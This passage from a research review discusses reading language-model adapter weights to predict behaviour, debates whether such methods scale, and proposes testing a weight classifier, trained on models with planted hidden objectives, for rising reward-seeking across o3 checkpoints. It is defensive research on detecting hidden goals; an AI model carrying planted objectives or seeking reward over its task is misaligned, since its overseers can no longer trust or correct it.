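Goel and colleagues are hopeful because their method improved steadily as they added training examples. They think it failed on unfamiliar kinds of training because their dataset was too small and uniform. They propose making more varied examples, letting the reader examine the model with and without the change, and training the reader to reason at length before answering. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) provide some further support in *W2T*. They converted every adapter to a standard form, so that different pairs of matrices with the same product look identical, and could then predict what an adapter does and how well it performs without running it.

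Reese and colleagues, who found weight analysis less accurate on larger networks, are more doubtful. TrojAI left models with more than about seven billion parameters to future research. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* also notes that the models tested so far are small, and that established techniques may be better for some proposed uses of reading and editing weights.

Both sides could be right about the evidence they cite. Goel and colleagues' examples all came from fine-tuning on a single topic or news story, where more data of the same kind should help. The doubts concern large models with many overlapping changes, and more single-topic adapters might not help there.

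Researchers could test this by training a weight classifier on models with planted objectives and then applying it, unchanged, to the four o3 checkpoints. If the classifier detects reward-seeking, its score should rise from the early checkpoint to the late one. The score would also have to stay flat over a similar run in which the model became more capable but not more reward-seeking. Otherwise, the classifier might only be measuring how long the model had trained.
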